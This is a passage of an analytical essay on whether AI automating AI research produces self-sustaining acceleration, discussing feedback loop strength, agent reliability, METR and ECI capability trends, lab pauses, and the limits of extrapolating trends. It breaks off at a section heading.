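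AI progress can also feed back on itself through the economy, as when income from AI products pays for more chips. When Cunningham and colleagues include these economic loops, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes easier to meet. But the condition then involves five more elasticities, and there is little direct evidence on how AI capability affects the economy. Their 15% threshold leaves these loops out, so a laboratory could fall short of it and still be part of an industry whose growth sustains itself, although more slowly.

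Better AI can also reduce the computing power it needs, so the same chips can run more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues find that this could push the total feedback above one even when the main loop alone would stay below one. In a METR experiment, however, the progress of agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human researchers' returns declined much more slowly. The agents' result came from a single run, but it suggests that more copies of current agents add little once they have found the easy improvements.

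Burtsev applies the same mathematics to laboratories that learn from one another. In one simulation, all three research groups start with reproduction numbers below one, but discoveries pass between them so readily that the network amplifies its own progress. The network gets from his halfway mark to his 80% mark in 2.8 years, faster than a group of more secretive laboratories that put more effort into research. He again chose the numbers for illustration, but if discoveries do spread this readily, an estimate for a single company could miss much of the feedback.

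### Starting the analysis at full automation

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, start from the point where AI does all the work of improving AI. With compute fixed, the research workforce then grows in proportion to the AI's efficiency, so G equals the returns to research. They estimate these returns at around 1 for software, based on values such as 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for a standard kind of optimisation problem and 1.4 for image recognition. They think software progress has a roughly 50% chance of accelerating by itself.

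They treat how sudden the transition would be as a separate question. The next table shows when G would exceed 1 if human and AI labour add together and experiments are not a bottleneck. Under these assumptions, G equals the returns to research multiplied by AI's share of research labour.

| Returns to research | AI's share of research labour when G reaches one |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never |
| 0.9 | Never |
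| 1.07 | 93% |
| 1.2 | 83% |
| 2 | 50% |

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range after allowing for limited compute for experiments. At the top of that range, progress could sustain itself while people still did half the work. At the bottom, progress would slow down even if a laboratory replaced all of its researchers with AI, though perhaps after a large initial gain from the extra labour.

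In this simple case, full automation causes no jump either. G rises in proportion to AI's share, so going from 99% to 100% strengthens the feedback by about 1%. If the last human task had been holding back all the others, automating it would make research output jump, but whether progress then kept accelerating would still depend on G.

Even acceleration that sustains itself can look gradual for a long time. Davidson and colleagues give the example of the human population, which on average grew faster as it got larger, because more people produced more food and more ideas for producing it. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, 660 years to double again, and 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. The returns were above one, on average, for most of that time, but for centuries nobody would have noticed any acceleration.

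Acceleration can continue without an explosion, in the strict sense of capability reaching infinity in finite time. Many models predict an explosion as soon as G exceeds one, but Ord shows that this prediction depends on the form of equation they use. With a slightly different equation, capability would still outgrow any exponential curve but never become infinite. He also shows that an explosion requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink rapidly towards zero. If every new model took at least a week to train and test, capability could grow enormously but would be finite on any given date.

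The way a laboratory would respond to a freeze on staff and chips changes sharply when G passes one, although the automated share, the loop strength and the pace of research can all rise smoothly through that point. If a government limited a company's chips to slow it down, it would succeed if G were 0.9, but at 1.1 progress would continue to accelerate, though more slowly than before. Current estimates of G are too uncertain for the government to know which case it faced.

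## Where sudden steps can arise in a gradual process

In the equations, AI takes over research tasks a little at a time and the feedback strengthens smoothly. But real laboratories release models on particular days, decide to move chips from one use to another, and sometimes stop training altogether. Any of these can add a sudden step to a gradual curve, apart from the steep gains that may come when AI takes over the last research tasks. Some steps only raise the level of capability, after which progress continues at the old pace, while others could change the pace.

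### Small gains in reliability

A gain of less than one percentage point in per-step reliability can greatly increase the amount of work an agent can complete. Suppose a task takes 100 steps in a row and a single mistake ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks. At 99.9%, it finishes 90% of them, and 37% of tasks ten times as long.

The small gain in success rate requires the agent to make a tenth as many mistakes, a reduction that developers usually achieve in stages.

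| Mistakes per 100 steps | 100-step tasks finished | Length of task finished half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 17 steps |
| 2 | 13% | 34 steps |
| 1 | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.5 | 61% | 138 steps |
| 0.25 | 78% | 277 steps |

For a team that did only 100-step tasks, agents would go from useless to useful within a few halvings of the error rate. But research tasks vary in length, so they become feasible at different times. If developers halve the error rate at regular intervals, the length in the last column doubles at the same intervals.

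Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's results roughly fit this pattern. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute a person would need for the task. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This would explain why METR's time horizons grew at the same rate for 50% and 80% success, since halving the failure rate doubles both horizons.

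Under the same assumption, the horizon for 99% success is a seventieth of the horizon for 50%. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. If horizons double every 131 days, AI agents would reach 99% reliability on 12-hour tasks a little over two years later. Work that tolerates few mistakes, such as unattended changes to a large training run, would therefore pass to AI much later than work that people can check easily.

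In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate and accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a curve with an extra parameter, k. The failure rate stays constant during a task if k is one, falls if k is below one and rises if it is above. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people, which suggests that both become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

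The value of k determines how much more work a gain in reliability makes possible. Halving the failure rate throughout a task multiplies the time horizon by 2^(1/k), which is 3.2 if k is 0.6, 2 if k is 1, and 1.4 if k is 1.9. If Hamilton is right, reliability gains have larger effects than the simple calculation implies.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that success curves cannot show that an agent's failure rate falls during a task, because they compare different tasks. Even if the failure rate were constant within each task, it would be lower for easier tasks. The agent's successes on long tasks would come mostly from the easy ones, so its overall success rate would decline slowly with task length. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

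Zhao instead looked at repeated runs of the same task. If all tasks of a given length are equally hard, an agent that succeeds half the time will succeed twice in a row a quarter of the time. If their difficulty varies widely, it will succeed twice in a row more often, because it almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others. In METR's records, Zhao found no model whose failure rate clearly falls during a task. For the leading models in the newer of two datasets, the median estimate corresponds to a k of about 1.9. But the evidence for a rising rate in that dataset disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that people were timed on. The method also relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and Zhao acknowledges that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and drafting. A k above one might simply mean that longer tasks get harder for AI faster than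 they do for people.

On each of these accounts, a sudden step requires a sudden drop in the failure rate. But the accounts leave it very uncertain when agents will become highly reliable. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on Hamilton's. At the recent pace of improvement, a 20-fold increase takes about a year and a half. A laboratory might therefore be surprised by when it can leave agents unsupervised, even if their reliability improves steadily.

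The way researchers measure task length can also create an apparent jump. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) compared how long 228 tasks take humans with how difficult they are for 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model that improved steadily would seem to improve quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and then slow down.

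### Releases and delays

A laboratory's methods improve from week to week, but its agents improve only when they get a new model or better software. Suppose agents become eight times as productive over a year. With one new model a year, the whole gain would arrive in a day. With a new model every quarter, each would multiply productivity by 1.7, and with a new model every month, each would multiply it by 1.2.

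Frequent releases have kept some recent steps small, such as the single ECI point between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Training a new leading model takes about three months, but Forethought points out that post-training takes much less time, so a laboratory can add some improvements between large training runs. It can also improve the software through which agents use tools, which requires no training.

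These faster routes matter because the delay before an improvement returns to research limits how fast feedback can compound. In the formula that Burtsev derives, the extra capability from an improvement can grow at most at a rate of ln(R)/delay, where R is his reproduction number. The shortest possible doubling time is therefore

doubling time = delay × ln 2 / ln R

| Reproduction number R | Six-month delay | Three-month delay | One-month delay |
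|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 44 months | 22 months | 7 months |
| 1.5 | 10 months | 5 months | 1.7 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 1 month |

Burtsev assumes a six-month delay in his main scenarios. If a laboratory cut the delay to a month by delivering most improvements through post-training, feedback could compound six times as fast without any change in R. But some improvements, such as new model architectures, need a full training run, so the quicker route might pass on fewer of the gains. If R fell from 1.5 to 1.1 as a result, the shortest doubling time would still drop from ten months to seven. If R fell below one, the gains would shrink from round to round, however short the delay.

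A shorter delay could therefore speed up progress without much better AI. But this would probably happen gradually, as developers moved one kind of improvement after another to the faster route.

### Moving chips to AI researchers

A company can give its agents more computing power much faster than it can hire people or build data centres. If using chips to run AI researchers becomes worth more to the company than using them to serve customers, it has a reason to move many chips to research at once. Forethought writes that leading laboratories had only a few hundred people working on software research in early 2025, and that this workforce could quickly grow to the equivalent of millions once AI could do their jobs. It cites estimates that research would initially go 2 to 20 times faster, but calls them very speculative.

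A laboratory gains less from adding agents if it takes the chips for them from experiments, because this makes the agents less productive. Suppose AI does all the research labour, and a laboratory moves from using 10% of its research compute for agents and 90% for experiments to an even split. It now has five times as many agents but 44% less compute for experiments. If labour and experiments have exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, as in Greenblatt's formula, research becomes only 1.9 times as fast. Raising the agents' share above 55% would slow research down again.

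In practice, the first extra agents would go to the tasks where they help most, and later ones would add less. A company also can't easily take chips away from the products that fund its research. It can't keep repeating increases like OpenAI's 100-fold rise in internal coding inference, because once agents have all the compute it can spare, the AI workforce can grow only if the company gets more chips or makes its models run on less compute.

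### Spurts in some parts of research

AI may also speed up some parts of model development long before others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until something that AI has not improved holds it back.

Suppose a training run uses 50 units of computation on each of two processes, and AI doubles the efficiency of one of them in every round of research. The total falls from 100 units to 75, then 62.5, then about 56, but it can never fall below 50. The run becomes 33% more efficient in the first round, 20% in the second and 11% in the third. Progress speeds up again only if AI starts to improve the other process too.

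A spurt can also end because a method reaches its limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example that a kernel running at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. Other methods have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a model cheaper to run, and least with architectures. If the spurts overlapped, overall progress could still be smooth, with one area speeding up as another reached its limit.

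Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe a similar pattern in the search for improvements. They compare improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while agents pick quickly but can reach only the lower branches. Each group finds a constant fraction of the apples still within its reach for each dollar spent:

apples left = λ · e^(−human effort − agent effort) + (1−λ) · e^(−human effort)

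Here λ is the share of apples that agents can reach, and each group's effort is spending multiplied by how quickly that group finds apples.

In a simple example, 100 improvements are left, agents can reach 40 of them, and people find 10% of whatever is left each month. Agents running a new model soon find 36 of the 40, which would have taken people over four months. People then continue to find 10% a month of the remaining 64, so the proportional rate of progress is the same as before. Running the same agents again would achieve little, because only four improvements are left within their reach. On a loose reading of the evidence, Cunningham and Shetty put the reach of agents in March 2026 at between a week and a month of professional work on an optimisation problem.

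Each new AI model should cause a jump in progress if it can take research a little further than the last one. Cunningham and Shetty still expect overall progress to look smooth, because new models and better agent software arrive frequently and AI also helps people with their own research. Human discoveries can also create new improvements for agents to find, an effect that the basic model of this process leaves out.

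The improvements that agents find also help to build the next model, which can extend their reach further. Suppose that improvements are apples on a tree, that an agent one centimetre taller can reach three more apples, and that each apple makes the next agent 0.4 centimetres taller. A gain of one centimetre then leads to a further gain of 1.2 centimetres, and growth sustains itself without people. If apples are scarcer higher up and an extra centimetre brings only two within reach, the next gain is 0.8 centimetres and growth dies out. A real threshold could therefore depend on how many undiscovered improvements lie just beyond the reach of current agents, which is hard to know in advance.

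### What agents add to a well-optimised program

METR (2026) tested how far agents could advance the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which people try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Participants had already cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026.

METR proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an agent would make equal progress. Below that budget, the agent is better value. From interviews with two leading contributors and an AI judge's estimates, METR calculated that speeding up training by 1% takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This cost had stayed about the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. METR says its estimate could be far off, partly because contributors also drew on published research and informal discussions.

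METR then ran six models as autonomous agents, each with a budget of up to $10,000 over five days. The agents started from a record of about 86 seconds set in March 2026. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when METR ran their final programs again. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, equivalent to one or two human contributions. The contest's maintainer described most of the agents' changes as "fiddling with knobs" and judged that only 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting.

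These results fit the apple-picking model fairly well. Newer models found improvements that older ones could not, but the gains were small and became more expensive as spending rose. The record they started from already included some improvements made by AI, which probably left fewer easy ones to find. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so more economical agents could achieve the same results for less. The study provides little evidence about people and agents working together, and companies have since released stronger models.

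The expenditure horizon can also jump when agents improve only moderately, as the estimates under different assumptions show.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Multiplying the human cost by 2.5 has the same effect as an agent finding 2.5 times as much at every budget. In the first two rows, this raises the horizon of Opus 4.8 more than 27-fold. If an agent eventually gave better value than people at every budget, its horizon would become infinite, even if agents had improved steadily. METR notes that many definitions would then count the work as automated.

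### Pauses

Companies can also cause sudden slowdowns by pausing work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI said it would pause much of the remaining training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models.

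A short pause in research mainly delays progress by the length of the pause. If algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year, a laboratory that stops all research for two weeks will have about 4% lower efficiency at any later date than it otherwise would. The actual loss could be smaller, because people can still analyse old results and prepare experiments, or larger, if teams need time to restart. Other laboratories may continue during the pause, so progress across the industry may slow by less.

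A company that delays a model's release may still use it to build the next one, although it loses revenue that could have paid for more chips. Stopping the model from using tools, by contrast, directly removes AI labour from research. If training and experiments continue as before, the size of the resulting slowdown would be useful evidence about whether AI has reached parity with the human staff.

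The controls that follow a pause may matter more than the pause. If every agent needs closer supervision from then on, improvements take longer to reach the next model and fewer may reach it, so the feedback is slower and weaker.

### A higher level or a faster pace

Most of these steps change how much research a laboratory does. Whether they change its pace permanently depends on the loop strength, G. Suppose a laboratory triples its staff and compute every year, has returns to research of one, and doubles its research effort overnight by moving chips to agents. At first, its algorithmic efficiency grows twice as fast. If G is constant and below one, the growth equation gives a pace 40% above the old trend after six months, 20% after a year and 6% after two years. The pace falls back because each further doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last.

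The laboratory keeps the lead it gained. If G is zero, its efficiency ends up twice as high as it would otherwise have been, and if G is 0.5, four times as high. The extra speed lasts only if G is at least one.

When G is below one, a new model, a transfer of chips or a batch of easy improvements therefore causes only a jump in level, however dramatic it looks at the time. A brief pause causes a drop in level. Better reliability also causes only a jump if it lets agents take over one more group of tasks and later improvements help research no more than before.

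A lasting change of pace requires a change in the feedback. This could happen if AI took over a task that had been holding up all the others, so that each further improvement in AI added more to research. It could also happen if agents became able to find a large number of useful improvements, but only until those ran out. A shorter delay between models would permanently speed up compounding if G was already above one, but otherwise would only make the same gains arrive sooner. Permanent restrictions on the use of agents could weaken the feedback.

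A jump in level and a lasting change of pace can look the same for the first few months. The laboratory that doubled its research effort would still be progressing 40% faster than its old trend after six months, so an observer would have to follow it through several more releases to see whether the extra speed was fading.

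## Whether feedback already shows in capability trends

Two public charts, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, cover several years of model releases. If AI contributed nothing to research, and staff and compute grew at steady rates, both charts would show roughly straight lines, with the time horizon plotted on a log scale. A feedback loop of constant strength would produce steeper straight lines, because it multiplies the growth from added staff and chips. The lines would curve upwards only while the loop was getting stronger.

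If feedback builds up gradually, capability trend lines should steepen from about 2025, when AI became useful to researchers. If feedback starts at a threshold near full automation, the lines should stay straight until AI can do nearly all of the research, then turn sharply upward. The threshold view therefore predicts a straight line today, but weak or steady feedback would also produce one.

### Two public trends

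Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year instead of about eight. Its later estimate, for September 2024 to September 2026, is 14 points a year. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the top score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. The pace has hardly changed since the 2024 increase, although AI has gone from writing a few per cent of Anthropic's code to writing most of it over that time.

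The doubling time of METR's time horizons is shorter when measured from a later start date, which could reflect either repeated acceleration or a single change of pace in early 2024. Tadepalli estimates a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 (95% confidence interval 162 to 223) and 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). METR estimates 89 days since 2024. These periods overlap and end with the same models. If the pace changed only once, the estimate from 2023 would include one slow year and the estimate from 2019 would include five, which would produce the same pattern.

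METR's most recent horizons are also its least reliable, and they cover the period when AI began to do a large part of the research. METR says its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it could only estimate Claude Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least" that long. Tadepalli points out that METR's suite has 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, but skilled people have completed only five of them under timed conditions. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%.

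### Why progress sped up in 2024

AI's help with research came too late to explain the acceleration. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, Popst argues that the ECI accelerated at least 18 months before coding agents helped anyone at a laboratory. His evidence for when agents began to help is anecdotal, but METR's trial in early 2025 also found no speed-up. In its original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected substantial automation of AI research only once horizons reached tens of hours. In March 2024, the horizon of Claude Opus 3 was about four minutes.

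A better explanation is that laboratories changed how they trained models. In late 2024, OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Such models use more computation per answer. Laboratories also began to train models specifically to act as agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* warned that agent training might bring only a one-time boost, after which growth would slow again.

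Popst makes a similar point about compute. Laboratories started with very little reinforcement learning, so they could expand it quickly for a while. A laboratory that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount thirtyfold without buying more chips. It can't do so again, because reinforcement learning would already take up 30% of the total.

Growth in compute explains the straight-line trends better than it explains the change in 2024. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that efficiency improves as laboratories spend more compute on experiments. Under these assumptions, steady growth in compute produces steady growth in horizons without any help from AI. OpenAI's research compute and the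 horizons of its models grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the link between compute and horizons by comparing models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in training compute but share nearly the same methods. Doubling the compute lengthened the horizon by about 37%. A single slope fitted both families well, though the trend flattened somewhat among the largest models.

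But training compute had already been growing four- to fivefold a year before 2024. If that growth and the 37% stayed the same, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve about 16-fold a year, instead of fourfold, for horizons to double every 131 days instead of every 196. For them to double every 89 days, it would have to improve more than 100-fold a year. The highest published estimate is about tenfold, so the new training methods probably lengthened horizons directly, by teaching models to keep working on long tasks, rather than only by saving compute.

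The choice of tests may exaggerate the change. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the faster trend, notes that METR measures only coding tasks, on which laboratories concentrate their efforts. It adds that the ECI, which combines dozens of benchmarks, sped up by about as much at the same time. So a focus on coding can't explain the whole change. But both measures consist mostly of problems with checkable answers, on which reinforcement learning works best. Progress on work that is harder to score may have sped up less.

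### How much feedback it would take to notice

Whether weak feedback would be visible depends on how much of the growth comes from software, meaning everything except training compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year. Combining this with 4.5-fold growth in training compute gives the 46% software share of horizon growth that Tadepalli uses, with a range of 31% to 71%. He also cites an estimate of 52% for an index like the ECI.

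The next table uses these two percentages to show how the trends would change if AI sped up software progress while compute grew as before. The calculation is rough and does not come from either paper.

| Speed of software progress | Doubling time of horizon | Growth of horizon in a year | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 15 |
| 20% faster | 120 days | 8.2-fold | 16.6 |
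| 50% faster | 107 days | 11-fold | 18.9 |
| Twice as fast | 90 days | 17-fold | 22.8 |

Nobody could detect a 20% gain in software progress from these charts. The doubling time would be 120 days, well inside METR's interval of 107 to 161. After a year, horizons would be about a fifth longer than otherwise, but METR's correction in March changed some of them by as much. The ECI would rise by an extra 1.6 points a year, but estimates of its recent pace already range from 14 to 16 points a year.

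Software progress would have to be about 50% faster to reach the edge of METR's interval. A constant loop strength, G, of one third would eventually produce that speedup, since feedback multiplies software progress by 1/(1−G). So one can't tell from the public trends whether G is 0.1 or 0.3.

A speedup is even harder to detect if AI began to help only recently. If software progress went at its normal speed for two years and twice as fast in the third, the average doubling time over the three years would be about 114 days, still inside the interval. The recent data alone would show the change more clearly, but they cover few models, and METR's horizon estimates for those models are its least reliable.

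Twice the software progress throughout would give a doubling time of about 90 days, almost exactly METR's estimate since 2024. This match does not prove that AI doubled the speed of software research, because the estimate covers the period in which reasoning models arrived, and AI contributed too little in 2024 to have had that effect. Doubled software progress should also have raised the ECI by about 23 points a year, but the ECI has not risen that fast.

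### A later acceleration at Anthropic

Laboratories say that AI is already speeding up their work. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that even a conservative reading of its evidence implied "compounding acceleration", and noted that time horizons now double roughly every four months instead of every seven. It cited horizons of four minutes for Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year after that. The horizon therefore grew 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. This growth is rapid, but it does not speed up as AI takes over more research. On METR's newer tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is only an hour, which would make the two increases 15-fold and 12-fold.

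Better evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which it calculates from both internal and public benchmarks. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Mythos Preview scored about 161 in April 2026, eight points more than Opus 4.6 scored two months earlier. A gain of that size used to take about six months.

It was unclear how much the pace had changed, because the estimate depended on where Anthropic started the faster trend. With a start at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, but with a start one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

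In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several explanations for the apparent speedup. Mythos Preview might be a fluke, or Anthropic might be catching up with its rivals. The company might have increased training compute by an unusual amount, since the model cost about five times as much to use. AI might have learned general skills for long tasks, or it might have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd doubted that AI had helped researchers enough to explain the speedup. He accepted an estimate that it had made them 1.6 times as productive, but thought this would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

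The catch-up explanation fits the early numbers well. Adding 15 points a year to GPT-5's 150 gives about 160 for the best model in April 2026. Anthropic's score of 161 was a jump for the company but close to the industry trend, although the two indexes are not directly comparable.

Todd suggested watching Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success, which he expected to be about six hours if the acceleration was real. METR's estimate was about three hours, but that was still more than the existing trend would have produced in the two months after Opus 4.6.

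METR's November assessment of Anthropic drew on more models, including three unreleased ones that finished training between July and October. According to The Indian Express, the doubled pace it reported was more exactly 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old pace, but that the unreleased models don't fit that pattern. Their results therefore make a fluke less likely and suggest that the acceleration was more than a one-time gain.

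METR was also confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, which counts against another of Todd's explanations. Its attribution of about 80% of the acceleration to AI is less firm. METR introduces it with the words "we guess", as quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

If METR is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. If software normally produces half of the growth in scores, AI must then have made Anthropic's software progress about 2.4 times as fast. That is higher than the figure of 1.9 and far above Todd's estimate of 1.2 times for overall progress in the spring. AI's help may have grown very quickly over the summer, or METR may have attributed too much to it. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported a few months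 earlier. This suggests rapid growth, though such self-reports have often been too high.

Besides Anthropic's redactions, another limit is that METR's estimate applies to "well specified tasks", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" in the statement printed by ETV Bharat. He also said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

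The acceleration at Anthropic is consistent with the steady trend in the public ECI. Suppose the top score is 150 and the leading companies gain 15 points a year, while another major company's best score is 140 and rises by 30 points a year. That company needs eight months to catch up. Until then, the top score rises at the same rate as before, even though one major company is progressing twice as fast as the leaders. The public chart also leaves out models that companies keep for their own use.

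### Naam's case that the pace has not changed

The technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam doubts that feedback is already driving progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he accepts that AI helps researchers and expects capabilities to keep rising quickly. But according to Noahpinion's summary of his argument, there is "no sign yet" that the rate of progress has increased.

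Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a G of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Constant feedback of that strength would eventually make software progress 11% to 25% faster, too little to notice on either public chart. The steady ECI trend is consistent with his estimate, but it would look much the same if G were 0.3.

His more distinctive evidence comes from tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents. On tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Their horizon at 80% success was about 15 minutes, both over the first seven months of 2026 and in July alone. If it had doubled every 131 days, as the horizon METR measures has since 2023, it would have grown about 2.6-fold between January and July.

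In November, Naam returned to the subject in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where he reported that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks had grown far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. He concluded that benchmarks exaggerate both what AI can do in real research and how quickly it is improving.

Naam estimates from ECI scores that GPT-5.6 Sol would have a benchmark horizon of about four hours at 80% success, 16 times the figure for OpenAI's own work. This difference in level is convincing, even though he concedes that the comparison is not like for like. Much of the progress on benchmarks may therefore do little for research, which would weaken the feedback.

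The flat trend is weaker evidence, because researchers choose which tasks to give to agents. Suppose in January they delegate only routine 15-minute tasks, and the agents complete 80% of them. By July, better agents complete 95% of the routine tasks, so the researchers start to delegate harder 15-minute tasks too, and the agents complete 65% of those. If half of the tasks are now the harder kind, the overall success rate is still 80%. A laboratory could avoid this problem by giving each new model the same set of real research tasks.

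Naam's figures describe OpenAI and METR's describe Anthropic, so differences between the companies could also explain why the figures differ. Naam says he used little from Anthropic because the company has not published comparably detailed data. He wrote his first essay before METR reported on the unreleased models, so he could not consider the best evidence against his view.

### What a smooth curve rules out

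The steady ECI trend since 2024 makes some kinds of feedback unlikely. If AI had doubled software progress at the leading laboratories for a year or more, while compute grew as before and ideas were no harder to find, the top public score should have risen by about 23 points a year. A sudden takeoff at any company that released its models would also have shown up in the scores. The data do not rule out feedback that speeds up software research by a fifth, feedback that began only a few months ago, or strong feedback in models that a company has not released. They also do not show how close G is to one, since Burtsev found that G can pass one without any visible change of pace.

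Growing feedback can still produce a straight line if research is also getting harder. Suppose that without AI, progress would have slowed from 15 ECI points a year to 12 as the easier ideas ran out, and that AI added three points a year. The chart would still show 15 points a year. Nathan Lambert makes a similar prediction in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He thinks models will become central to AI development, but friction will use up much of the benefit, so progress will look more linear than exponential.

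Researchers could also mistake higher spending for feedback, because a curve can bend upwards without feedback if laboratories spend much more. Noahpinion cites work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had accelerated but that each further unit of progress had required more research spending. To distinguish feedback from higher spending, researchers would need to know how much staff time, experimental compute and AI labour went into each gain in capability, but the public charts show only the gains.

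## How far present trends can be extended

Forecasters often predict AI progress by extending a curve of past capability. The view that feedback builds up gradually seems to justify this:

1. AI already contributes to AI research.
2. Its contribution changes smoothly.
3. Present growth therefore already contains the feedback.
4. So extending the present curve carries the feedback forward.

The first premise is true, and the evidence supports the second, at least for coding. The third follows from the first, although the feedback may still be too weak to see in the public charts. The last step does not follow, because a curve reflects the feedback only at the strength it had when the data were collected, and that strength can change a great deal even if it changes smoothly.

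### When a fitted line works

Extending the past trend works if the loop strength, G, stays constant and staff and compute keep growing at their old rates. When G is constant, feedback multiplies progress by the same factor every year, so a forecaster need not know G, or even that there is any feedback. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects staff and compute to grow more slowly in later years, which is one reason its forecasts have a long tail of late dates.

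If G rises as AI takes over more of the work, a line fitted to past data will fall below the actual path. Suppose a laboratory triples its staff and compute every year, its returns to research are one, and G rises from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9 in steps two years apart. The growth equation used earlier then gives the following path.

| Years | Loop strength G | Doublings of algorithmic efficiency, first year | Second year |
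|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 3–4 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 5–6 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 9.6 |

At the end of year 4, three forecasters predict progress over the next two years. The first extends the average pace so far and expects 5.4 doublings. The second extends the pace of year 4 and expects 6.9. The third assumes the pace will keep rising by 25% a year, as it did in year 4, and expects 9.8. The laboratory achieves 15.1, so even the third forecast, which allowed for acceleration, is about a third too low.

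Someone who had measured G and expected another step of the same size would have been right. Cunningham and colleagues recommend this approach, calling the work of estimating G, tracking it and extrapolating when it might pass 1 "arguably the most important empirical exercise" for judging whether self-sustaining acceleration will occur. G also gives earlier warning than the pace of progress. In year 3 of the example, G doubled while the pace rose by only a fifth.

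When G is close to 1, small errors in it change the prediction a lot. If the forecaster had expected G to reach 0.8 instead of 0.9, the prediction would have been 11 doublings, and at 1.0 it would have been 27. Current estimates of G differ by much more than 0.1.

G also becomes harder to measure as feedback strengthens. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort gives the exact returns to research only when progress is steady, and Cunningham and colleagues don't expect it to be steady if feedback becomes strong. In year 5 of the example, research effort is already growing quickly but efficiency hasn't caught up, so the division gives returns of 0.84 instead of 1. A researcher using this method would estimate G at 0.76 when it was 0.9.

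### When the line overshoots

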